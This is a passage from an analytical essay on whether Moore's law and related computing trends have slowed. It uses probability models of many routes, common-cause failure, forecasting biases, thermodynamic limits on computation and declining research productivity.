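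Some researchers had forecast the slowdown correctly. In 2000 Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, in *Clock Rate versus IPC*, concluded that gains in clock speed would diminish and that wires would not speed up along with transistors, so the performance of conventional designs would grow much more slowly.

The industry tried many routes to a faster clock. Intel designed a processor around very short steps so that its clock could run faster. Manufacturers replaced aluminium wires with copper, stretched the silicon in the channel to speed up electrons, and introduced high-k insulators and then fins. Most of these changes produced better transistors. But a faster clock always meant more heat from the same area, and with the voltage no longer falling, none of these improvements could offset that at the old rate for long. Heat was therefore a shared cause of failure for every affordable route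 to a faster clock.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on each chip. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The End of Moore's Law* that this kept the total number of operations per second rising, but a simple program does not run faster on more cores. According to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, single-thread speed, the speed at which one processor works through one sequence of instructions, grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 but by only 3.5% a year from 2015 to 2018. At those rates, the doubling time rose from about 20 months to 20 years.

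### Memory and disks

The trend in main memory, which usually consists of DRAM chips, stopped a few years later. Veedrac's essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) argues that computing hardware still has a great deal of room to improve, but concedes that DRAM prices and capacities followed a clear exponential until about 2010 and then stagnated. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which needs enough surface to hold a readable charge. When the capacitor's footprint shrinks, manufacturers have to make it taller, and Veedrac expected capacitors about 100 times as tall as they are wide. In late 2025 memory prices rose steeply as AI data centres bought up much of the supply.

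Veedrac considered it "all but inevitable" that another technology would replace DRAM, because there were so many candidates and the need was so great. This is the argument from many routes applied to memory. Veedrac's candidates included 3D XPoint, which Intel gave up in 2022, and a memory that stores bits in carbon nanotubes, which has not reached the mass market. DRAM is still the standard main memory in 2026. A replacement may still come, but it will not restore the trend of the 2000s, because the measure is now more than a decade behind it.

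Hard disks have a similar history. Manufacturers increased the number of bits per square inch by roughly 40% a year in the 2000s, but at well under half that rate in the 2010s. Magnetic grains that are too small lose their direction through heat alone, while more stable materials are harder to write on. The main workaround is to heat the spot with a laser during writing. Engineers were already working on this before the slowdown, but drives that use it became widely available only in the mid-2020s.

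*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Rieber, 2014) quotes Kurzweil's claim that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially. By 2014, clock speed, memory and disks had all fallen below their earlier trends.

### The dispute over cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. For decades the cost of that silicon hardly changed. Moore told Gibbs that Intel sold silicon for about a billion dollars an acre, up from about half that when he started in the business. Nearly every gain in density therefore made transistors cheaper.

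A billion dollars an acre is about 25 cents per square millimetre. Veedrac put the price of a cutting-edge wafer at around $20,000 in 2021. For a 300 mm wafer, that is 28 cents per square millimetre, before packaging, testing and the chip designer's profit. After inflation this is not a dramatic rise, and density grew far more over those 24 years. But small increases in price matter when density grows slowly. If a new generation raises density by 60% and the price of silicon by 50%, transistors get only 6% cheaper.

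According to imec, smaller chips are no longer always cheaper. Intel said throughout the 2010s that its cost per transistor was still falling. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because manufacturers keep their costs secret and the answer depends on which chips are compared.

### Dead by one measure, alive by another

People use the name Moore's law for many different trends, as Moore observed in 1995, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the law is dead. The Economist called it "at once dead and alive" in December 2023, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

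Whether Nvidia's largest chips have kept pace with Moore's law depends on what counts as a chip. The A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors. The B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024 and shipped in quantity in 2025, has 208 billion, so the count doubled about every two years, as Moore's law requires. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined in one package. Each piece has 104 billion transistors, so the count per piece took about four years to double.

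Transistor counts can also overstate gains in performance. Veedrac compares two Nvidia graphics cards, the GTX 590 of 2011 and the RTX 3090, which came out nine years later with 9.4 times the transistors but ran games only 5.4 times as fast. Nominal speed can overstate gains too. The RTX 3080 can in theory do almost three times as many calculations per second as its predecessor, the RTX 2080, but it ran games only 1.65 times as fast.

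The recent record for calculations per dollar is weaker still. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, questioned whether hardware was still getting cheaper at the usual rate, and Coyle and Hampton, as described earlier, found a slowdown from the mid-2010s. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 in 2020 at $699 and the RTX 5080 in 2025 at $999. By Nvidia's published specifications for standard 32-bit arithmetic, the newer card offers only about a third more calculations per second per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. Chips for AI have improved faster, partly because they calculate with fewer digits.

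Gains in energy efficiency have slowed less. The energy of one switching operation is proportional to C·V², where C is capacitance and V is voltage, so under Dennard scaling it fell by a factor of κ³, or 2.8, each generation. With a fixed voltage it falls only by a factor of κ, or 1.4, though better designs have made up some of the difference. The most efficient supercomputer on the Green500 list did 4.5 billion calculations per joule in November 2013 and about 73 billion in November 2025, doubling every three years.

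| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | Doubled every 2 years, 1971–2021 | Doubled every 2 years, 2020–2024 (Nvidia) |
| Transistors per piece of silicon | Doubled every 2 years, 1971–2021 | Doubled every 4 years, 2020–2024 (Nvidia) |
| Clock speed | Doubled every 2.3 years, 1971–1997 (Intel) | Rose by about 60% from the mid-2000s to 2025 |
| Single-thread speed | 52% a year, 1986–2003 | 3.5% a year, 2015–2018 |
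| Calculations per joule | Up 2.8-fold per generation from shrinking alone | Doubled every 3 years, 2013–2025 (best supercomputers) |
| Calculations per dollar | Doubled about every year around 2001 (Kurzweil) | Up by about a third, 2020–2025 (Nvidia gaming cards) |

### Brooks and Veedrac on the end of Moore's law

Brooks declared Moore's law over in early 2017. He explained the law with a pile of sand. A digital circuit only has to detect whether a pile is there, so engineers can keep halving the pile and the circuit still works. Halving has to stop at a single grain, and Brooks thought chips had almost got there, because features of 5 nm would be only about 20 silicon atoms wide. He knew that calculations per dollar were still rising on an updated version of Kurzweil's chart. But the latest points were for multicore chips and graphics processors, which speed up only some kinds of work,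 and he called the change in what the chart measured "a bit of a sleight of hand".

He is right about the chart, but the grain of sand is less convincing. By 2017 names such as "5 nm" identified generations of chips and no longer gave the size of a transistor. Veedrac puts the density of Nvidia's chips from the 7 and 8 nm generations at about 50 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density each transistor, with its share of the wiring, occupies a square about 140 nm across, or more than 500 atoms. The size of atoms did not yet limit the transistor as a whole, though it did limit some parts, as it had limited the gate insulator a decade earlier.

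Brooks also expected the end of Moore's law to bring a golden age of new computer designs. While conventional chips doubled in power every two years, he argued, they caught up with any radically different design before it was finished. His examples are Lisp machines, which were computers built for a language used in AI research, and Japan's "fifth generation" project. If he is right, a successful route holds back its alternatives, and some of them get a serious trial only after it slows. A forecaster could then undercount the routes while the trend continues, but the trend might also slow before the neglected ones are ready.

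Veedrac's evidence is that transistor density has doubled every 2.5 years for five decades with very little deviation. The essay also puts the total gain at more than 30 million-fold, but 50 years at that rate gives only about a millionfold gain. The lower figure is more plausible. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres. Transistor counts have since grown 25-million-fold, which a millionfold gain in density and a chip 25 times as large would account for. So the two-year doubling of transistor counts in Moore's law has come partly from bigger chips.

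Veedrac concludes from this record only that a "history of false alarms should give you some caution" about a new alarm, unless it comes with qualitatively better reasons. Veedrac also says that Moore's law will certainly end, and that the end could be near or sudden, citing Dennard scaling as proof that such a trend can break abruptly.

A long list of false alarms is weaker evidence that a trend will continue than it looks, because until the trend ends, every forecast of its end that has come due is wrong by definition. In the Chip History Center's *When the death of Moore's Law*, the analyst Dan Hutcheson puts his own record on Moore's law at 38 to 0, but anyone who had bet on continuation every year would have a similar record until the year they lost. The record does show that one common reason for alarm, an obstacle a few years ahead with no known solution, predicts very little, since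 the industry has faced such obstacles most of the time. The Chip Letter quotes Mark Bohr of Intel joking that the end is "always 10 years away".

Someone who followed Veedrac's advice in 2000 might have dismissed Agarwal and colleagues along with Timp. Both had good physics, but Timp's limit applied to one material, which could be replaced, whereas the limits on clock speed came from heat and slow wires, which affected every design then in use. The difference is easier to see in hindsight, but it suggests that when someone predicts a new limit, it is more useful to ask whether the obstacle affects one route or all of them than to ask how many earlier alarms were false.

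Density has continued to rise since the two essays appeared. Brooks expected 7 nm chips in about 2019 and reported doubts about 5 nm, and manufacturers have since passed both. But Nvidia's largest chips have fallen behind Veedrac's trend. The A100 has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre and the B200 roughly 130 million. Density therefore doubled in about four years, whereas doubling every 2.5 years would have tripled it. One company's products are a small sample, and Nvidia made the B200 with a refined version of an older process. Veedrac also relied on an industry roadmap that implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by around 2028. To reach that from the B200, Nvidia would need almost three doublings in four years, about twice the historical pace.

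## The probability of a slowdown with many routes and many obstacles

Gwern's remark that a technology has to "fail in all ways" translates into a short formula. The result changes greatly if a trend faces several obstacles or if the routes can fail together. Most of the examples use invented probabilities, because nobody has measured the success rates of technologies that do not exist yet. The examples show how much the result depends on each assumption.

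### Several routes past one obstacle

Suppose a trend faces one obstacle and engineers have n routes past it. Route i works with probability p_i, and the outcome of one route has no bearing on the others. The trend stops only if every route fails, which has probability

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If five independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For ten routes with a 20% chance each, it is about 11%. An engineer who correctly judges each proposal unlikely to work could therefore still be wrong to expect the trend to end.

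Each additional route helps less than the one before. If each has a 30% chance of working, the fifth route cuts the chance of total failure from 24% to 17%, and the tenth cuts it from 4% to 3%. A single route with an 83% chance of working is as good as five with a 30% chance each.

### Several obstacles in a row

Most trends face more than one obstacle. To keep shrinking transistors, chipmakers needed finer printing, a better gate insulator and a way to control short channels, and solving one of these problems did not solve the others. If any one obstacle is enough to stop the trend, engineers have to overcome all of them. Writing p_ij for the chance that route i gets past obstacle j, the chance of overcoming obstacle j is

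q_j = 1 − (1 − p_1j) × (1 − p_2j) × …

and, if everything is independent, the trend continues with probability q₁ × q₂ × … over all the obstacles.

If each obstacle has three independent routes around it, and each route has a 50% chance of working, engineers overcome a given obstacle with probability 87.5%. With five such obstacles, the trend continues with probability 0.875⁵, or about 51%. A slowdown occurs if all three routes around any one obstacle fail, even if the other twelve would work.

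The table gives the chance that the trend continues when every route has a 50% chance.

| Routes per obstacle | 1 obstacle | 5 obstacles | 10 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 88% | 51% | 26% |
| 5 | 97% | 85% | 73% |

The bottom row should encourage optimists, because a few more routes per obstacle make up for many more obstacles. For a 90% chance that progress continues, engineers need six routes per obstacle if there are five obstacles, and only ten if there are a hundred.

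A slowdown is more likely when the routes are spread unevenly. Suppose four obstacles have five routes each and the fifth has only one. The trend then continues with probability 44%, which is lower than with fifteen routes spread evenly, even though there are now 21. The total number of routes is therefore a poor guide to whether the trend will continue. A forecaster learns more by looking for the obstacle with the fewest good routes. Gwern likewise makes an exception for steps that have only one known method.

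The formula also assumes that engineers can combine any solution to one obstacle with any solution to another, which isn't always true. Intel's new gate insulator, for example, worked well only with a metal gate. In the extreme case, there are three complete designs, and engineers can't mix solutions between them. If each design has to get past all five obstacles, with a 50% chance at each, it succeeds with probability 1/32, and the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 9%. If engineers could mix the same solutions freely, the chance of success would be 51%. Real technologies fall somewhere between these two cases.

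### When one cause defeats several routes

All of these figures depend on the assumption that failures are independent, which safety engineers learned long ago not to make. A chemical plant may have two pressure sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown. If each is out of order 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are out of order 0.01% of the time. But a technician may have miscalibrated both, or both may share a pipe connection that solids can block. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide such a shared cause into a root cause, such as the technician's error, and a coupling factor, which makes several components vulnerable to it. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, the same staff and the same location.

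The most common way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ, and assumes that a shared failure disables every component. If technicians inspect the two sensors at intervals of τ, the average probability that neither works when the plant needs them is roughly

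[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

The first term is the chance that both sensors have failed separately, and the second is the chance that a shared cause has disabled both. (A sensor's chance of having failed rises from zero to λτ between inspections, so it averages λτ/2, while its square averages (λτ)²/3.) If λτ = 0.02 and β = 10%, the first term is about 0.0001 and the second is 0.001. Shared causes then account for a tenth of each sensor's failures but about nine-tenths of the risk that both are out of order. Adding sensors would shrink the first term but not the second.

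The same reasoning applies to routes. If a shared cause of failure has probability c, and the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that all of them fail is

c + (1 − c) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

With c = 15%, the probability of a slowdown given five routes, each with a 30% chance of success, rises from 17% to 29%. Ten such routes would lower it to 17%, but adding more could not lower it below 15%. Once there are more than a handful of routes, most of the remaining risk comes from c, so a forecaster who wants a better estimate should study the shared causes before looking for more routes.

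The p_i in the formula are the routes' chances of success if the shared cause does not occur. A forecaster who says "30%" may already allow for a shared cause such as the money running out. In that case each route's chance without the shared cause is 0.30/0.85, or 35%, and the chance of total failure is 25%. The beta-factor model also starts with a figure that includes the shared cause, because it divides up a failure rate that engineers already know.

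A shared cause with a 15% probability would account for 21% of the failures of a route that fails 70% of the time. That is high by the standards of safety engineering. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, puts this share, β, between 1% and 10% for sensors, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, and an older checklist by Humphreys ranges from 0.1% to 30%. But designers of safety systems deliberately separate their components and use different kinds of equipment, which nobody does for a whole technology. Engineers can also estimate β from records of past failures. Forecasters have no such records for routes, so any value of c for a technology is a guess. Even for sensors, Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary.

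The assumption that a shared cause blocks either every route or none is also too simple. If the shared cause with a 15% probability would block only three of the five routes, the chance that all five fail is 22% rather than 29%. Some shared causes only make every route slower or more expensive, while others block every route, as heat did for the affordable ways of raising clock speeds.

Dependence between routes can also make a slowdown less likely. When one route fails, its engineers and budget may move to the others and improve their chances. The failures are then negatively dependent, and the chance that all routes fail is lower than the product of their individual probabilities of failure. For example, after the managers of the Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge, they could concentrate on three other processes. This benefit depends on the sponsor continuing to pay, so it offers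 no protection against a loss of money or interest that affects every route.

### When different routes turn out to be one

Routes can be dependent even if no event connects them, because a forecaster does not know how hard the problem is. Suppose the obstacle is equally likely to be hard, giving each route a 10% chance of success, or easy, giving each a 50% chance. Each route still has a 30% chance overall. But the probability that five routes all fail is 31%, compared with 17% if they were independent, and for ten routes it is 17% compared with 3%. These probabilities are higher because extra routes help much less if the obstacle is hard.

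When routes can fail from a shared cause, each failure lowers the odds for the routes that remain. In the earlier example with a 15% chance of a shared cause, the failure of all five routes raises that probability to 51%, so a sixth route that looked like a 30% prospect now has about a 15% chance. If the routes were independent, it would still have a 30% chance. Someone who responds to each failure by pointing to the next untried idea with the same confidence as before is implicitly assuming independence.

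The mathematician Daniel Murfet has raised a more radical objection in the case of AI. He accepts that there seem to be many ways to succeed before the evidence comes in, but argues that in hindsight everything that works turns out to be a minor variant of one method. If five routes, each with a 30% chance of success, are really one method, the chance that all fail is 70%. A forecaster who considers this as likely as full independence should put the chance that all fail at about 43%.

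Hindsight alone does not prove the objection, though. In a raffle with one winning number, ten tickets with different numbers are ten times as good as one, but ten tickets with the same number are no better than one. Learning afterwards that a single method worked therefore does not show whether having the other routes improved the odds. The relevant evidence is whether the things that would have stopped one route would also have stopped the rest.

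Variants of one method can also provide enough separate routes past an obstacle. Bigger lenses, better coatings and shorter wavelengths kept optical lithography going after 1977, and they counted as separate routes because they did not all depend on the same limit. They would not have been separate if the obstacle had affected every use of light. The number of routes therefore depends on the obstacle, and a forecaster has to count them again for each one.

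### Reaching a goal once and keeping up a rate

A trend, unlike the Manhattan Project, needs repeated successes. Suppose that at each two-year step there is a 5% chance that no route delivers the next doubling. The trend then survives ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A forecaster could therefore be 95% confident about each next step and still put the probability of a slowdown within twenty years at 40%. For the trend to have a 90% chance of lasting twenty years, the risk at each step has to be about 1%. If each step has five new independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the risk per step is 17%, and the trend has a 16% chance of surviving all ten steps.

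Treating the risks at each step as new and independent is a simplification. A route that works may last for several steps, as fins did for transistors, and a route that nobody needed this time may be useful later. But routes also run out. Suppose each successful route provides one doubling. A 90% chance of at least one success requires seven routes, each with a 30% chance of working. A 90% chance of at least ten successes requires about 45 such routes, without accounting for whether they arrive in time.

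The successes also have to come on time. If a measure has been doubling every two years and the next technology comes five years late, with no improvement in the meantime, the measure falls a factor of 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, below its trend. Even if it then doubled every eighteen months, catching up would take fifteen years. Over twenty years that include one such delay, the measure improves 181-fold instead of 1,024-fold, for an average doubling time of 2.7 years.

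Whether this counts as a slowdown depends on the forecast. A prediction of a doubling every two years was too high by a factor of 5.7, but a prediction that the doubling time would stay under three years was right. Optimists and pessimists can easily misunderstand each other here, because a 181-fold gain falls short of the first prediction but clearly doesn't mean that progress has ended.

The difference also affects what counts as success for a single route. A new material might have a 50% chance of ever working but only a 20% chance of delivering a full doubling within two years. With three such routes, the chance of eventually overcoming an obstacle is 87.5%, and the chance of doing so on schedule is 49%. If five such obstacles must all be overcome, the chance of success is 51% eventually and 3% within the same two years. An argument from many routes can therefore be very good evidence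 that a technology will arrive but poor evidence that a trend will hold.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the argument to the development of an intellect far beyond the human level. He considers five paths: artificial intelligence, detailed emulation of a human brain on a computer, biological enhancement of people, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organizations. He thinks having several paths makes superintelligence more likely, since the others stay open if one is blocked. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives two reasons for calling superintelligence a serious possibility within this century: there are alternative paths to it, and intelligent systems can help to improve intelligent systems.

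Bostrom's conclusion does not depend on any particular rate of progress, so a five-year delay would hardly affect it. But the number of paths matters less than it seems, because an unlikely path adds little to the total probability. For example, he thinks brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to lead to superintelligence. If the other four paths together have a 60% chance, adding an independent fifth with a 2% chance raises the total to 60.8%.

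The paths are also not independent. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom writes that work on brain emulation would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI before emulation succeeded. Because even an unsuccessful emulation project could help the AI path, total failure is less likely than multiplying the paths' probabilities of failure suggests. But emulation and AI both need a great deal of computing power, so both would be set back if computing stopped getting cheaper. One would have to weigh these effects to estimate how much having five paths raises the probability of success above that of the most promising path alone.

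### How people estimate these chances

People rarely work through such formulas, and their intuitive estimates tend to be too high when several events must all happen and too low when only one of several must happen. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment from Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), in which participants chose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. The single-event bet was an even chance of drawing a red marble. One series bet required seven red marbles in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, which has a probability of 48%. The other required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag in which 10% were red, which has a probability of 52%. Most people preferred seven in a row to the even bet, and the even bet to at least one in seven draws, so they chose the less likely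 bet both times.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman explained this as anchoring. People start from the probability of the single event, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. They therefore overestimate the chance that a whole series of things will go right and underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen.

Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often made an even cruder mistake, judging "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two by itself, which is impossible. The participants' answers were consistent with averaging the two probabilities. Someone who averages a route at 60% and another at 20% gets 40%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 68%. A person who reasons this way will find the case for continued progress weaker each time an optimist adds a far-fetched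 route.

These results support Gwern's complaint that pessimists give too little credit to alternatives. But the same experiments imply that people are too confident about getting past a long series of obstacles. Forecasters could make both mistakes about a trend that needs at least one route past each of several obstacles, and the mistakes would push their estimates in opposite directions. The experiments don't show which mistake is larger for a real technology. In most of them, participants also knew the odds or could work them out, which forecasters cannot do. Practice may not help much, either. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that when people were given more experience with the single events, their estimates of the combined events tracked the true values more closely but remained too high.

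A different error makes a series of obstacles look more dangerous than it is. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which he did.

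Arbital describes several mistakes that can make the product of many stages' probabilities too low. Each probability must assume that all the earlier stages succeeded, and people do not adjust enough for what those successes would teach them. They also overlook ways to skip a stage. Because people prefer moderate probabilities, anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

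A simple example shows how much the first mistake matters. Suppose a candidate is either strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance, and both are equally likely at the start. The overall chance of passing any one stage is 50%, as in Silver's list. But the chance of passing all six is 27% instead of 2%, and a candidate who has passed four is almost certainly strong, and so has an 81% chance of passing the other two. An industry that has already overcome four obstacles on time may likewise be better at overcoming obstacles than an outsider assumed. Dependence of this kind makes it more likely that an industry gets past a whole series of obstacles than if the outcomes were independent, but it also makes it more likely that a set of alternative routes all fail.

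Multiplying the probabilities of stages is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability takes the earlier stages into account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI whom Arbital quotes, goes too far in concluding that nobody should estimate probabilities this way. Without multiplication, people would tend to rely on their intuition about the whole series, which the gambling experiments suggest is too optimistic.

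Listing alternatives can mislead in the same way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by TFD, observes that slight overestimates of many alternatives add up to a large overestimate of the total. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, which makes the chance that at least one works 40%. A forecaster who gives each route 10% arrives at 65%. With twenty routes, the two figures are 64% and 88%. Few readers would object to 10% for a speculative technology, and hardly anyone could show that 5% is more accurate. TFD adds that people seldom calculate the total and just say that the case is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

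Experiments give some reason to expect such overestimates. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judged a hypothesis more probable when the researchers split it into specific possibilities, and less probable when they split its alternative. One group of students gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Others estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and although these three categories together cover exactly the same deaths, their averages added up to 73%.

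An optimist who lists ten ways to build a better chip will probably raise an audience's estimate of the chance that progress will continue, and a pessimist who lists ten ways progress could fail will lower it, even if the audience learns nothing new from either list. The effect can reverse if the examples are strange, because they can make the whole category seem less likely.

Splitting a hypothesis into parts can improve the estimate, because a list reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise forget. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the students who judged the categories separately were closer to the truth. Forecasters of technology have no comparable records to check against, so when a list raises their estimate, they cannot tell whether it corrected an omission or created an exaggeration.

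People can underestimate or overestimate the probability that at least one of several events will happen, depending on how they estimate it. In the gambling experiments, people knew the probability of each event and guessed the total, and their guesses were too low. In the experiments on splitting, they estimated the probability of each part themselves, and the parts added up to more than their estimate for the whole. A forecaster is therefore likely to underestimate the total after glancing at a list of routes, and to overestimate it after assigning a probability to each route and calculating. Comparing the results of both methods shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

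A forecaster who compares routes carefully will still miss a shared cause if they ask only about each route individually. Someone who considers ten new chip materials one at a time will think about the chemistry of each, but may never ask what would happen to all ten if customers stopped paying for faster chips.

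## What can stop every route at once

The routes share several possible causes of failure: customers who stop paying, physical limits, research that keeps getting more expensive, and dependence on a few suppliers or on a government's permission. Each has slowed or stopped at least one long trend. Optimists have a reply to each, though some replies are much better than others.

### The minimum energy of a calculation

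Heat ended the growth of clock speeds because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. Thermodynamics sets a more general limit. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases a bit. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case, so two possible states have become one. This lowers the bit's entropy by k·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at absolute temperature T means heat of at least

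E = k·T·ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. Chipmakers got past the limit that Timp calculated for silicon dioxide by using a new insulator. Landauer's formula doesn't depend on the material, so they can't get past his limit that way while their machines erase bits.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the energy of switching one logic gate at 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 30,000 times Landauer's limit. They nevertheless expect conventional chips to stop improving long before they reach it. (CMOS is the silicon technology in almost every processor.) They estimate the energy of one calculation as

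E = n·Q + n·C·L·V².

The first term covers the n transistors that switch during the calculation, each of which gives off heat Q. The second covers the wires between transistors. These wires have average length L and capacitance C per metre, and the chip charges them to voltage V.

Ho and colleagues give each quantity a range. Random thermal motion would flip bits if Q were close to Landauer's limit, so they put Q between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at a time, so n is at least 30. Control circuits could raise n to 3,000. The voltage is now about 0.7 volts and might fall to between 0.1 and 0.6. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up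 the energy saved.

If every quantity is at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges and reached a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit calculations per joule. Adjusted for the number of digits, that is 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote. One standard deviation below or above that estimate gives about 40 times or about 1,000 times. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 40-fold gain would take 14 years, a 207-fold gain 21 and a 1,000-fold gain 27. Nvidia's later B200 is already about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, according to the company's published specifications.

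A limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Suppose chips eventually cost nothing to make, efficiency improves 207-fold, and the price of electricity stays the same. Computing would then be about 2,300 times cheaper than in 2023, or 11 doublings of calculations per dollar, and could not get any cheaper.

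Estimates of this kind have a mixed record. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Frank put the limit for the technology of the day at around 10 billion calculations per joule. The best supercomputers now do about seven times as many, because manufacturers have replaced the technology he was writing about. Ho and colleagues also restrict their estimate to one family of technologies, leaving out optical and analogue computing, carbon nanotubes, and chips that calculate inside their memory. A chip at their central estimate of the limit would still use about 70,000 times as much energy per calculation as Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, so these alternatives could in principle do much better.

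Reversible computing would avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing bits. An ordinary AND gate loses information, because three different pairs of inputs all produce the output 0. A reversible gate's inputs can always be recovered from its outputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation reversibly. The computer keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards to return the record to blank.

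A reversible chip would also have to recover the electrical energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. Charging a capacitance C abruptly to a voltage V wastes ½·C·V². Charging it gradually over a time t, through a resistance R, wastes about (R·C/t)·C·V², so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much. The chip therefore saves energy by running slowly, so it needs more circuits to do the same work per second. It also needs extra memory for its records, a power supply that can take energy back, and very precise timing. Transistors leak current the whole time, so beyond a certain point running more slowly wastes more energy than it saves.

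Ho and colleagues consider reversible computers very hard to build with present chip technology. Reversible computing is a good reply to the claim that thermodynamics forbids further progress. But it is a weak reason to expect the next twenty years of progress to arrive on schedule, because engineers would have to redesign most of the computer before seeing much benefit.

### When each improvement takes more research

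Every route needs researchers, and a trend can slow because each further improvement takes more of them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that higher pay doesn't look like more effort. The number of researchers needed to keep Moore's law going has risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen 18-fold, or by about 7% a year. The paper finds a 41-fold fall for the US economy as a whole since the 1930s. It concludes that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

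These figures imply a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden stop. On the chip figures, each doubling of transistor counts makes the next one take about 15% more work. If the number of researchers stopped growing today and everything else stayed the same, the doubling time would rise from two years now to 3.4 in ten years and 4.7 in twenty. Transistor counts would grow about 80-fold over those twenty years instead of about 1,000-fold.

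Drug discovery has fared worse. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold, even as sequencing DNA and screening chemicals became enormously cheaper. They suggested several causes that affect new drugs no matter how they are found. For example, regulators had become more cautious, and each new drug had to improve on a growing stock of cheap older ones. Better ways of finding candidate drugs do little to solve either problem.

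But the decline did not continue. Bloom and colleagues, who counted researchers instead of dollars, found that research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. US drug approvals have since risen to around 50 a year, about twice as many as in the late 2000s. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so a count of approvals may overstate the recovery.

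Some economists reject the measure of research productivity. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that it divides each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years. The delay alone makes little difference to the trend. If research takes ten years to pay off and effort grows by 7% a year, today's growth comes from a research workforce half the size of the current one. Measured productivity is then half the true value every year, but both fall at the same rate. The objection is stronger where knowledge goes out of date. When pests adapt to a crop, some researchers have to work just to keep yields from falling. Alston and Pardey, who draw mainly on US agriculture, do not dispute that research effort has risen much faster than productivity growth.

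The economist Brad DeLong asks in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Going from a million transistors to two million and from a billion to two billion both count as one doubling, though the second adds a thousand times as many transistors. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that researchers have become less productive. It does not support a forecast that an exponential trend will continue, because that forecast is about percentage growth.

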